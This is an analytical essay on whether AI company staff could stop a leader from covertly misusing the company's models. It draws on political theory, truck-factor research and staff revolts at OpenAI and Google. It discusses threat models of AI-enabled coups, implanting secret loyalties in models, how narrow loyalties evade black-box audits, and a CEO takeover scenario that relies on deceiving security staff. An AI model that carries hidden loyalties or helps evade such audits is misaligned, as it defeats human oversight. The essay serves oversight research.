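# Cooperation needed to run an AI company versus cooperation needed to misuse it

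## The claim that staff restrain the leaders of AI companies

An AI company needs many people to operate, but a leader who wanted to misuse its systems in secret might need far fewer. *Operating cooperation* is the work a company needs from its people to keep training, serving and selling its models. *Misuse cooperation* is the help, knowing or unknowing, that a leader needs from others to use the company's systems for a secret and illegitimate purpose. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who train, test, run and sell its models, and 20 of them can alter the models or the logs of what people have done to them. If most of the employees stopped work, the company would soon have little to sell, so operating it takes close to 1,000 people. Misusing its systems might take all 20 people with special access, only two of them, or two of them plus many colleagues who don't know what their work is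 for.

The gap matters because several writers see *staff leverage* as a check on the people who run AI companies. Staff leverage is the power employees have over leaders because they can refuse to work, leave or speak out.

### What the company does, and who does it

A frontier AI company develops models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. In the first stage, training, researchers choose the data and methods, engineers write the training code, and infrastructure staff keep the computing clusters running. Running the clusters is a separate specialism. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, mentions clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training produces the *model weights*, a very large set of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who can run or alter the weights controls the model, whether or not they have formal authority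 over it.

Other teams test the model. Evaluators measure what it can do, and red teams (staff who play attackers) try to get harmful behaviour out of it. Developers train the versions they release to refuse certain requests, and put filters around them. A *guardrail-free model*, or "helpful-only" model, lacks that training and those filters, so it will help with requests that the public version refuses. Staff routinely use such models in their work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups might use AI to take power, the research organisation Forethought noted that employees of AI companies had access to these models. It expected that access to narrow as the models grew more dangerous.

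After training a model, the company has to serve it, which means running many copies around the clock, keeping them fast and cheap, and watching for abuse and break-ins. The company also needs sales staff, lawyers, accountants and support teams to sell the model and bring in money for the next training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

Most of these people never touch the weights, and some, such as recruiters and account managers, have no means of doing so. *Privileged access* is permission, which ordinary staff lack, to change or copy models, training data, computing clusters or logs. In the invented company, only the twenty have it. The chief executive may not be one of them, and might have to ask an administrator for help. He or she might instead demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, on the ground that it would make the work go faster. Forethought thinks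 employees would find it hard to prevent this even if they wanted to.

One form of misuse is to deliberately give an AI system a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The system would seem to work for its users or its institution while it advanced someone else's interests. In April 2025 Forethought judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because it would take a great deal of technical work and the deception that developers could train into models at the time was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expected the difficulty to shrink as AI systems took over more of the research, since it was partly due to the amount of labour required.

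### What counts as a covert seizure

A *covert seizure* is an attempt to gain illegitimate power that depends on staying hidden until it is hard to reverse. In the version discussed here, the head of an AI company, or a few people at the top of it, use the company's own systems. Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI, and is discussing systems far more capable than those of 2025.

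An outsider who steals the weights has to get past the company's security staff, and the leaders want those staff to stop the theft. But when a leader misuses the systems, the security staff work for the person they would have to stop.

A company that grows rich and influential within the law is not carrying out a covert seizure of power, even if it wins customers, hires lobbyists and ends up with more sway than many people would like. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because a leading company could lengthen its lead by lobbying for restrictions on its competitors, as Forethought points out, and a long lead would make a later abuse easier. But employees, journalists and rivals have some chance of seeing this influence and contesting it as it grows.

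People can take sides in an open power struggle because they know it is happening. When the board of one AI company dismissed its chief executive, staff threatened to leave en masse and got him back, which Brookings counts as evidence of staff power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, which is also open, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put his directives first, and officials resign over it. Someone who attempts a covert seizure of power tries to keep people who might refuse to help from learning what they would be helping with.

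### Why staff might be expected to stop it

According to the staff-leverage claim, the leaders of an AI company cannot train or run its models by themselves. They depend on researchers and engineers who are scarce and could easily find work elsewhere, and many of these people care what their work is for. If a leader tried to grab power, they would refuse to help, quit or go to the press. The company would be worth little without them, so a leader who could foresee all this would not try.

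The claim that these staff are scarce is the easiest part to support. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on researchers leaving Google DeepMind, whose departures raised doubts about whether the company could win the AI race. A leader who wants to win has good reason to keep such people content, but it doesn't follow that their leaving, or threatening to leave, would defeat a secret plan.

The reasoning behind that step is much older than AI. Étienne de La Boétie, later a French judge, was still a student when he wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* in about 1552–53. He wanted to understand why whole nations put up with a single tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him", as the English version titled *Anti-Dictator* has it. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he depends on other people to spy on his subjects and beat them. La Boétie told the subjects, "Resolve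 to serve no more, and you are at once freed," and argued that the tyrant would fall without a fight if they stopped supplying him.

La Boétie later wrote that "only four or five" people maintain the dictator, and he called this the mainspring and secret of domination. That earlier passage, read alone, would support a much more confident version of staff leverage than his full account does. In the full account, five or six people have the dictator's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under the six, and six thousand under the six hundred, with posts in the provinces or in the handling of money. He wrote that this cord ties millions to the tyrant. He did not expect the inner circle to refuse on principle, since they had joined for the spoils, but he did think them dangerous to their master. He observed that the closest favourites of former dictators had commonly been their killers.

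La Boétie therefore counts two groups, the multitude whose obedience sustains the tyranny and the handful who manage it. The six who manage it work through the six thousand, who govern the provinces and carry out the cruelties on their orders. If the people lower down stopped, the six would be as helpless as the tyrant. A person with privileged access to an AI model works through a machine, so there may be few subordinates between the decision and its effect. The number will vary from one company to another, and La Boétie's account applies only to the extent that subordinates are needed.

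David Hume made a similar division in 1741. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that force is always on the side of the governed because they outnumber their rulers, so rulers can rely only on opinion. By opinion he meant the belief that the government is advantageous, or at least as good as any other that could easily replace it, and the belief that certain people have a right to power or to their property. He thought fear and the hope of reward could add to a ruler's authority over particular people but not create it, since one man can overpower only a few others by his own strength.

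Hume said that the maxim held even for the most despotic governments, but his example narrows it a good deal. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, against their wishes, but he had to lead his mamluks or praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion". A despot therefore needs willing support only from the people who hold the weapons. Hume also wrote that a government is secure when a belief in its advantages prevails among most people in the state *or* among those who have the force in their hands, so a ruler could be secure with very few supporters if those supporters controlled the force.

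It was Gene Sharp, the American theorist of nonviolent action, who turned the idea into a working theory of resistance. He set it out in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action, Part 1* (1973) and more briefly in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990). Rulers' power, on his account, is not intrinsic to them. It comes from six sources:

- authority, meaning the legitimacy their subjects grant them
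- human resources, the number of people who obey and help
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors such as habits of obedience or a common faith
- material resources, including money, transport and communications
- sanctions, the punishments they can impose

Each of these sources of power depends on cooperation, including sanctions, because somebody has to carry them out. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980), Sharp said that a ruler's paid "helpers" and agents can withdraw their cooperation, as can the general population, and that the ruler would weaken roughly in proportion to the loss of the sources they supplied.

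Sharp's version is the closest of the older ones to staff leverage, because skilled employees supply the kind of resource he lists. He held that noncooperation has to be widespread, continue despite punishment, and be organised, because a ruler can deal with scattered individuals one by one. Its effect depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions join them, and how much the ruler depends on those people and institutions. This dependence matters a great deal for the invented company. If the 980 employees without privileged access walked out, the company would lose nearly all its staff, but a plan that needed only the other twenty would be unaffected, except to the extent that it also needed the company to stay in business.

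Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic, raised further difficulties in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989). Workers could in principle oppose an oppressive ruler by walking off the job, but he wrote that in practice status, skill and wages divide them, favours tie some of them to the regime, and many benefit from the system they might want to resist. He added that a typical firm could easily replace its workers if they all left. He thought that dividing people into rulers and subjects worked badly inside a bureaucracy, where nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. He also observed that the theory works best "when there is an obvious oppressor". A leader attempting a covert seizure of power tries to avoid looking like an oppressor. Martin still considered Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than the structural theories he compared it with.

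### The claim applied to AI companies

AI staff seem to be an exception to Martin's point about hiring, and the Brookings commentary starts from that exception. Its author, who had invested in AI for more than a decade, attributed AI researchers' power to supply and demand. Thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary technology firm, but an "accomplished AI technologist" had once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He acknowledged that the number had since grown, but said that few people could advance the technology further and that standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. Losing staff could therefore be fatal to an AI company. He called these employees society's first and last line of defence, and reported that executives at the companies agreed in private that their workforce might be the most powerful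 in modern history.

The evidence for this is one investor's experience, some private conversations, and a second-hand estimate that was already out of date when he passed it on. He acknowledged the limits, writing that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a model and that leaders control the budgets. He added that people had resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, and that others would take their place, "often with similar ideas". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that losing staff could be fatal, unless companies fear losing many people at once or a few they cannot replace.

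His central argument was that creating anything new requires many people, so a small number of committed employees is enough to influence development. He meant influence over hiring, research priorities and the way companies evaluate their models, and he suggested staff representatives on boards and works councils like those in other countries. His argument and proposals concern models still in development. Once the weights exist, what anyone can do with them depends partly on who has access to them, and not directly on how many people were needed to produce them.

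Garrison Lovely, a journalist and author of a book on the race to automate human work, made a more urgent case in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* in May 2026. He wrote it after Google DeepMind employees in the UK voted to unionise, partly over military contracts. By then, he noted, researchers were commanding billion-dollar pay packages. He called them irreplaceable in training more capable models, and argued that without legislation their labour power was one of the main ways to influence what the industry does. He put little trust in executives' consciences or voluntary promises. He wanted organised staff to make giving in to a government's demands worse for a company than resisting them.

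Lovely also saw two limits to this power. He thought workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a contract with the Pentagon, but he did not expect them to turn those employers away from their main aim of building AI that replaces human labour. He also thought workers would lose their leverage once AI systems can do all of AI research and development, because companies will then be able to replace their most expensive employees with chips. He mentioned growing talk that this could happen within the year, but expected it to take longer.

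Neither piece is mainly about covert seizures. The Brookings piece is about the ordinary influence of skilled employees over products and policy. Lovely has serious fears of authoritarian rule, but they concern governments using AI under contracts that employees knew about and could protest against. It would be unfair to read either writer as promising that staff would stop a secret plot by their own chief executive. Still, a reader could easily infer "they cannot abuse it without us" from "they cannot build it without us", and talk of a first line of defence makes that mistake easier.

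Forethought comes closer to connecting the two. Its report observes that even dictators today rely on other people to serve as soldiers and civil servants and to keep the economy working, which spreads power through a society. The worry is that AI systems loyal to one person would take over those jobs. Anthropic has tried to make the AI itself a source of restraint. Its constitution for its Claude models, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* in the *California Law Review*, compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and instructs it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model that reliably did this would be one more party whose cooperation a leader needed, unless the leader could use a version trained without that disposition. The restraint would then depend on the people who can make such a version or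 get access to an existing one. The remaining questions are whether these are the same people the company needs to build its models, and how many of them a leader would have to win over.

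## What it takes to run the company, and what staff can stop by leaving

The figure of close to 1,000 people for the invented company is an upper limit, because few companies need every employee on any given day. The number an AI company needs depends on which activities its leaders want to continue and for how long. Keeping an existing model online until next month takes fewer people than training its successor. An exact definition of operating cooperation therefore has to specify an activity (training, serving or selling models) and a period. It is the work without which that activity would stop within that period, even if the company hired or reassigned everyone it could in the meantime.

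Only some of an AI company's employees make its models better, cheaper or easier to sell, and fewer still do work that nobody else could pick up in time. If a recruiter leaves, the next hires arrive late. If an evaluator leaves, the company knows less about a model but can still release it. But if only one engineer understands the software that spreads a training run across thousands of chips, and that engineer leaves, the run may stand idle until somebody else learns how the software works.

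How soon a walkout hurts the company depends on who leaves. If the engineers who keep a service online leave, the software keeps running until something breaks. Users then notice within minutes, and the repair can take hours longer without the people who know the system. If researchers leave, customers may not notice until the next model is late or disappointing, which may take months. A research walkout therefore seriously threatens a company's plans for next year but does little to stop something its leaders mean to do next week.

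### How few departures stall a software project

Software engineers use the *truck factor*, or bus factor, to measure how much a project depends on particular people. It is the number of people who would have to resign or be hit by a truck before the project was in serious trouble. A *blocking group* is a set of people who can prevent an outcome by jointly refusing to cooperate, and the truck factor estimates the size of the smallest group that could stop development.

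Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it from the record that a project keeps of every change to its files. They gave each developer a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score anyone has for that file. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and stops when the remaining authors cover less than half of the files. The truck factor is the number of developers it has removed.

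Suppose a project has ten files with one author each. Ana is the author of four, Ben of three, Carla of two and Dev of one. If Ana leaves, six files still have an author. If Ben leaves too, only three do, so the truck factor is two.

The researchers applied this to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The truck factor was one in 34% of the projects and two in another 31%. The highest was 57, for the Linux operating system, excluding its hardware drivers. The result depended heavily on which files they counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when they counted the installation recipes contributed by thousands of people, and two when they didn't.

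They also asked developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people the program had picked out. Developers agreed for 24 of the 62 projects with usable answers, agreed in part for six and disagreed for 27, mostly because they thought others could take over. One developer pointed out that the people named were paid to do the work, so the project would hire replacements. An AI company would also try to hire replacements, although its search might take longer.

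Later studies looked at what happens when the key developers leave. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,932 popular projects and counted developers as gone if they had contributed nothing for a year. In 315 projects (16%), all the key developers had left. New ones took over in 128 of those, and usually a single newcomer was enough. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) did the same for 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular, and found that almost 90% had lost their whole core team at least once. Only 27% of those had attracted a new core developer.

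Small projects explain some of that fragility, but the raw counts may still understate it. Programmers often contribute under several names, which makes knowledge look more widely spread than it is. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) merged these duplicate identities across 5.87 billion code changes, which raised the measured share of projects that depended on a single developer from about 90% to 96%.

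But this evidence is mainly about open-source software, much of which volunteers write in their spare time and drop when they lose interest. The researchers who devised the 2016 method warned against generalising from it to closed-source systems. Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Factor In Practice*, studied a case closer to a company. They surveyed 269 engineers, who generally thought the bus factor was an important problem, and tested a revised measure on 13 projects at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Their measure counted code reviews and meetings as well as writing code, because a senior engineer may write almost nothing and still know the most about a system. It did slightly better than the older method at identifying the people colleagues considered essential. They also cited a median team size of five, so two key people may be a large part of a team.

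AI-written code creates a further problem for the truck factor. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the measure worked only because people who wrote code usually had to understand it. When an AI system writes a module and an engineer approves it, the record may name the engineer as the author even if the engineer never read it. Wheeler concludes that no reweighting of the record can repair the measure. He offers a prediction to test his argument but no new data. The objection is especially relevant to AI companies, where models write much of the code.

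These figures therefore don't give a truck factor for an AI company, but they do support the view that headcount is a poor guide to dependence. If a company has many systems it cannot do without, the key people on any one of them, perhaps only two or three, can stop the company by leaving together if it cannot replace them quickly. That gives them a lot of leverage, while everyone else may have much less than the headcount suggests.

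### Twitter with a fifth of its staff

Elon Musk's staff cuts at Twitter tested how many people a technology company can lose. The company had 7,500 employees when he bought it in October 2022, according to *‘Sometimes things break’*, a March 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Jordan News. Semafor reported that he laid off about half of them almost immediately, and further rounds followed. In April 2023 he told the BBC (2023) that staff numbers had fallen from "just under 8,000" to 1,500.

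Twitter became less reliable, though it didn't suffer the collapse that many users expected. NetBlocks, an organisation that tracks internet outages, counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, found only one failure of the entire service in six months. But it also found 208 incidents affecting performance or availability over three months, up from 100 in the same months a year earlier.

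The loss of a team can go unnoticed until something breaks. On 8 February an employee accidentally deleted data from an internal service, and many people could no longer tweet. Engineers took several hours to diagnose the fault and restore the data from a backup. Fortune (2023) reported that the team able to fix the problem had left in November, so its absence did no visible harm for nearly three months.

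In March an engineer made a faulty change that broke links and images across Twitter. According to Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday*, that person was the only reliability engineer on a project that affected several critical systems, and the company had fewer than 550 full-time engineers left. Platformer reported that the repair took all morning, while ThousandEyes measured a 60-minute disruption. The staff cuts were probably not the only cause of the outages. Some employees blamed fragile code that Musk had inherited, and he had shut one of the company's three main data centres in December.

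The work of protecting users also suffered. Regan (2024), in *eSafety Commissioner*, reported the Australian online safety regulator's finding that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by a third and its safety engineers by 80%. According to the Australian Computer Society, the company responded 20% more slowly to reports of hateful tweets and 75% more slowly to reports of hateful direct messages. The regulator's summary, *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, says only that the slowdown coincided with the cuts. Still, an owner can evidently keep the service running without many of these people. If the same is true of an AI company, the staff who watch for abuse have less leverage than their importance to everyone else would suggest.

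Fifteen hundred people were enough to keep Twitter going, but Musk did not think they were enough to run it well. "We absolutely need to hire people," he said in May, as Fortune (2023) reported. He had also been able to choose who stayed, because his associates screened the staff for technical ability before cutting thousands of them. A leader facing a walkout would not have that choice, and the 1,500 people who remained might not include anyone who could restart a failed service.

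Technical staff at IgniteTech, a business software company, openly resisted working on AI but failed to stop the company's shift to it. *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes how the chief executive, Eric Vaughan, ordered everyone to work on AI in 2023 and met resistance, most of all from technical employees. He replaced nearly 80% of the workforce within a year, according to headcount figures that Fortune reviewed. By his own account, the company's 2024 profit margin was near 75% before interest, tax and similar items. He also said the process had been extremely difficult and that he did not recommend it.

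Cuts like Twitter's would do more harm to an AI company. Twitter was still offering a product that its former staff had built, but a company at the frontier has to keep producing better models or fall behind. Because researchers are scarce, it would also be harder to hire again after the cuts.

### When staff have threatened to leave

OpenAI's staff made the most successful threat to leave so far. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. *OpenAI's Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt* (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023) reports that by Monday afternoon almost 95% of the company's roughly 700 employees were threatening to resign. They demanded that the board reinstate Altman and that all its members resign. The board agreed to the first demand, and Altman returned as chief executive.

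Several things made this threat unusually strong. Nearly everyone joined it within three days. Microsoft had hired Altman almost at once, which made it easier to believe that his staff would follow him. Employees also owned part of the holding company between the nonprofit and its commercial arm, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty. Hood and colleagues quoted a law professor, Yaron Nili, who said he had hardly ever seen employees act so quickly or forcefully.

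The revolt is good evidence that staff can overturn a decision, but it is an odd precedent for the idea that they restrain their leaders. The board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, and the staff used their leverage to restore him against its decision. Whether or not the board had good reasons, the staff undid a restraint on him. They also were not responding to a secret act by Altman.

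### Petitions, protests and a union at Google

Google's employees have mostly objected to whom their company sells to. Their clearest success concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees who knew about the contract wanted Google to give it up, and after widespread opposition the company did not renew it in 2019. But the project continued without Google. Lovely notes that Palantir took on the work and that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that the US has since used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

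Google took a harder line in 2024, when employees protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. The contract dated from 2021 and was publicly known. Google dismissed 28 protesters, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), while Lovely says 50. The lower figure may cover only a first round of dismissals. The protests did not end the contract, and staff were still campaigning against it in 2026.

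In early 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Later more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. Both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway, as did five others. Anthropic had refused to sign a similar deal without guarantees on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the US government labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's management made the decision to refuse, so it is weak evidence of what staff can force a company to do.

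The employees knew enough about the proposed deals to object before Google signed, but they will probably know much less about what happens under them. The agreements allow "any lawful use", according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. They reportedly rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but do not let the companies veto what the government does. Because the work is classified, most of the people who built the models cannot check how the Pentagon uses them, which makes a particular use much harder for them to oppose than the contract was.

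The campaign to unionise Google DeepMind in Britain grew partly out of these failures. One employee told The National that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had given "non-answers" at staff meetings. In a vote of DeepMind staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union, 98% backed a bid for recognition. Recognition would cover at least 1,000 people, but the vote does not show how many of them supported it, since only union members were polled. The workers wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI and to restore its dropped pledge not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools. They also demanded an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

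If Google refused, they said they might hold "research strikes". Staff would stop doing work likely to improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant, but would continue making minor updates so that managers would not notice. The strikes would withdraw labor from the part of the company that depends most on skilled people, but they would take effect slowly. A weaker Gemini next year might hurt Google badly, but the Pentagon would still have the current version.

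Google did not recognise the unions voluntarily. On 12 November 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied for a binding ballot to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report by WIRED, quoted a union official who accused management of treating the talks as box-ticking. Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith from the outset and listened to staff on both sides. However, Kelly's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (2026) reported that Google had agreed earlier that month to let a different union speak to its employees across the UK, although access is much less than recognition.

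Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December, before the ballot, that it would cover 1,200 London staff. A victory would not by itself end a military contract. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reports that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. Organisers want to bargain for a right to refuse certain projects, which looks closer to a working condition than a say over Google's customers does.

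Companies can also pay more to keep people they cannot easily replace. When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they secured promises that no military would use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any AI with general human-level abilities. The board met once, in 2015. The founders tried to break away in 2017, but according to Lovely, Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. The founders probably had as much leverage over an AI laboratory as anyone has had, and Google later dropped the policy on harmful uses as well.

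OpenAI's staff won when nearly all of them threatened to leave at once, on behalf of a chief executive who wanted to come back. Google's staff won once, over a single contract. They have had less success since, when they asked for more and only a minority of the company took part. These few cases are mixed, and they probably leave out some of the staff's influence, because nobody can count the contracts that executives never pursued for fear of a revolt.

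In each of these disputes, employees knew what they were objecting to. The board's decision was public, and staff learned of the military contracts in time to organise against them, even if they knew little about how customers would use the technology. The disputes therefore don't show whether staff could stop a leader who hid the act itself. A successful secret misuse could not be among these cases, because employees who never learned of it would have had no reason to sign a letter or threaten to resign.

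## Whose cooperation a covert misuse needs, and how access rules change the number

A leader who keeps a plan secret from most of the staff may still need help from a few who have permissions or skills that the leader lacks. Misuse cooperation is the help without which the leader, given his or her existing permissions, skills and tools, could not achieve a particular aim or could not hide it for long enough. It can be defined exactly only for a particular aim, just as operating cooperation can be defined exactly only for a particular activity and period.

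Whose cooperation a leader needs depends on what access the leader already has, so it can differ between two companies of the same size with the same models. A chief executive with an account on the strongest internal model can use it without anyone's help, but one who has to ask for an account needs an administrator. If any of eight administrators could open the account, seven can refuse without stopping the leader, because the leader and the eighth are a *sufficient group*, a set of people who together can bring about an outcome without anyone else's help.

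### Private use, changed loyalty and copying

A leader might want to use a powerful model privately, change whom a model serves, or copy a model out of the company, and each aim requires the help of different people.

Private use means that a leader runs the model for their own ends without colleagues knowing what it is doing. The leader might ask it how to outmanoeuvre a board, a rival or a government. They don't need to alter the model, but they do need an account, enough computing power, and the silence of anyone who reads the usage records. Forethought worries most about a leader with exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's. If employees, auditors and officials could all use the same model, they would have similar help in opposing the leader.

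Changing a model's loyalty is a bigger job. Someone has to alter its training, the altered model has to pass the company's tests, and the company has to deploy it. A leader who managed this would also gain more, because customers and government offices would be running the disloyal model.

Copying a model out means moving the weights to computers that the company does not control. A spy has an obvious reason to do this. The head of the company has less reason, since he or she already controls the company, but a private copy would remain available if the head were dismissed or new monitoring rules were introduced. The copy would be of little use without many specialised chips to run it on. Copying may therefore take few people inside the company but several outside it to supply the machines and keep them running.

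### What each role controls

Infrastructure administrators manage the accounts, storage and clusters that everyone else depends on. In practice they determine who can open a model or change a file, and often who can alter the logs. A leader without the right permissions probably needs help from at least one administrator for any of the three aims, while a leader who already has the permissions may need none. That help may also be brief, since an administrator could grant access and resign the next day without undoing it, whereas engineers have to work every day to keep a service online.

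Researchers and evaluators who use guardrail-free models already have the access a leader would want for private use, but a leader who can get the same access doesn't need their help. They matter more as witnesses, because they know what the strongest model can do and would be hard to mislead about it. As long as they can use it too, the leader's access is not exclusive. To copy the model, a leader needs someone who can read the weights, which an account for using the model doesn't normally allow.

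If the company has no guardrail-free version, someone has to make one. Forethought suggests that companies could avoid training such models. But it notes that technical staff often retrain models during their research, and that any retraining could produce a version that breaks the original rules. So more people may be able to supply a guardrail-free model than officially have access to one.

A leader who wanted to change a model's loyalty would depend most on the staff who do post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discussed this in August 2025 in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He thought post-training staff were better placed to help than alignment researchers, whose job, as he imagined it, was to test for accidental faults. The leader would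 ideally recruit both, but might not need the testers if the post-training team could see how the tests worked. Davidson gave this as a reason to keep the two teams' work apart. The leader would then probably need someone from each team.

Few chief executives could do this technical work themselves. *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), points out that the people who can do it are also a risk in their own right. Junior researchers and engineers work directly on training data and weights, and they attract less attention than an executive would. One of them might help a leader, or might tamper with a model for his own reasons, and rules that applied only to executives would not restrain him.

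Security and monitoring staff investigate unusual activity. They do not run or train models, so a leader planning a covert misuse could do without their labour, but would need them either to miss the misuse or to take no action against it. Even a handful of these staff can be a serious obstacle, provided that their monitoring covers executives. The leader might also need them to grant an exemption from the usual controls, and one of them could then stop the plan by refusing, unless a colleague could grant it instead.

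Other staff decide which work runs on the company's chips. Whether a leader needs their cooperation depends on the scale of the plan. A single conversation with a model takes very little computing power, but thousands of copies working for weeks would use capacity that other teams wanted. Forethought expects senior figures to have a lot of influence over this allocation and perhaps to direct more computing power to their own projects. An executive's large project would not look unusual at an AI company, so the staff who schedule it might help without suspecting anything.

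In the invented company of 1,000, everyone in these roles would be among the 20 people with special access, or close to them. The rest of the staff would have no part in any of the three aims.

### How many people the published accounts involve

In April 2025, Forethought judged that nobody could easily give a prominent model a secret loyalty without others noticing, which implies that the number of people who would have had to cooperate was then fairly large. On AXRP four months later, Davidson still thought that hiding a secret loyalty would be very hard, for several reasons. Models' personalities were unreliable, so a company could not be sure how an altered model would behave. Employees might run their own tests, and some had better tools for this than outsiders did. There would be records of the training data. Even if nobody noticed at the time, somebody might invent a better test five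 years later and try it on the stored weights.

These are mostly reasons why a leader would have trouble keeping the secret. A few people might be enough to make the change, but the plan would also depend on an unknown number of others going years without finding it.

More recent work makes detection look less certain. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes research models with narrow secret loyalties. As the title indicates, auditors could miss these loyalties if they saw only the models' answers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) thought existing models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many different situations, though they expected this might change soon. Forethought's concession therefore still seems to hold for the broad kind of loyalty that would be most useful in a seizure of power, but by a smaller margin than in April 2025.

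Kastner's *How an AI Company CEO Could Quietly Take Over the World*, a scenario published in October 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is set at a company where AI systems already do most of the research. The chief executive holds many of the necessary permissions himself and gets the rest by giving a false reason to a few employees on the security and alignment teams. Only he knows the plan. The scenario illustrates how a misuse can involve far fewer people who know about it than people who help. But it is a story written to show how a takeover might happen, so it can't be used to determine how many people a real company's controls would require.

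In a note, Kastner asked whether a small group would be more likely to succeed than a lone leader. A group's members have more access between them, and fewer people remain outside the group who might report it, but capable AI systems might make human allies largely unnecessary. Kastner also thought that many of today's best-known authoritarian regimes looked more like takeovers by one person, who may have used others who knew little of the overall plan. Kastner left the question open. Each recruit brings the leader some permissions and leaves one fewer potential informer, but a recruit who changes his mind becomes a far more dangerous informer.

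The AI Futures Project's members put the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, given that AI systems do not take over by themselves. Their estimates would be higher if the question included small groups. Davidson roughly estimated a 10% chance of an AI-assisted coup in the United States, whether by a president or a company, and called the number "very made up". The estimates show that some people who have thought hard about the problem take it seriously. But they are guesses, and the tenfold spread within one small team suggests that nobody can calculate the probability with much precision.

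### What outsiders know about access

All of these accounts would be easier to judge if companies published how many people can read their weights, change them, or use a model without guardrails. Davidson and his interviewer both admitted on AXRP that they did not know exactly how the companies organised their teams. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how companies arrange the internal use of their own models. Staff may use versions with different safeguards and permissions from the ones on sale, and some of the most advanced systems might never be released, which would leave customers with no version to examine.

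Companies' statements about their security standards are a little more informative, because a standard has to specify whom it is meant to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is a set of protections for models that the company considers more dangerous than earlier ones. According to *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), the 2025 version is robust to "basic insiders" but not to highly sophisticated ones. A chief executive with technical helpers is hardly a basic insider, so an outsider can't infer from the standard that it would stop the people at the top, or even that Anthropic meant it to.

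The best-known work on protecting weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation, whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* grades security by the attackers it could withstand. Banerjee and Aarne borrow its levels for their own proposals:

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees | about 10 | up to $1 million |
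| SL4 | standard operations by capable intelligence agencies | about 100, for about a year | up to $10 million |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to 1,000, over several years | close to $1 billion |

The security levels make sense for attackers who have to force or trick their way in, since more people and money make that easier. They do not fit a chief executive, who might need only a permission that comes with the job or that a subordinate feels unable to refuse. A company could spend heavily to move from SL3 to SL5 and still depend on one person's good behaviour, unless it applied the same controls to its leaders.

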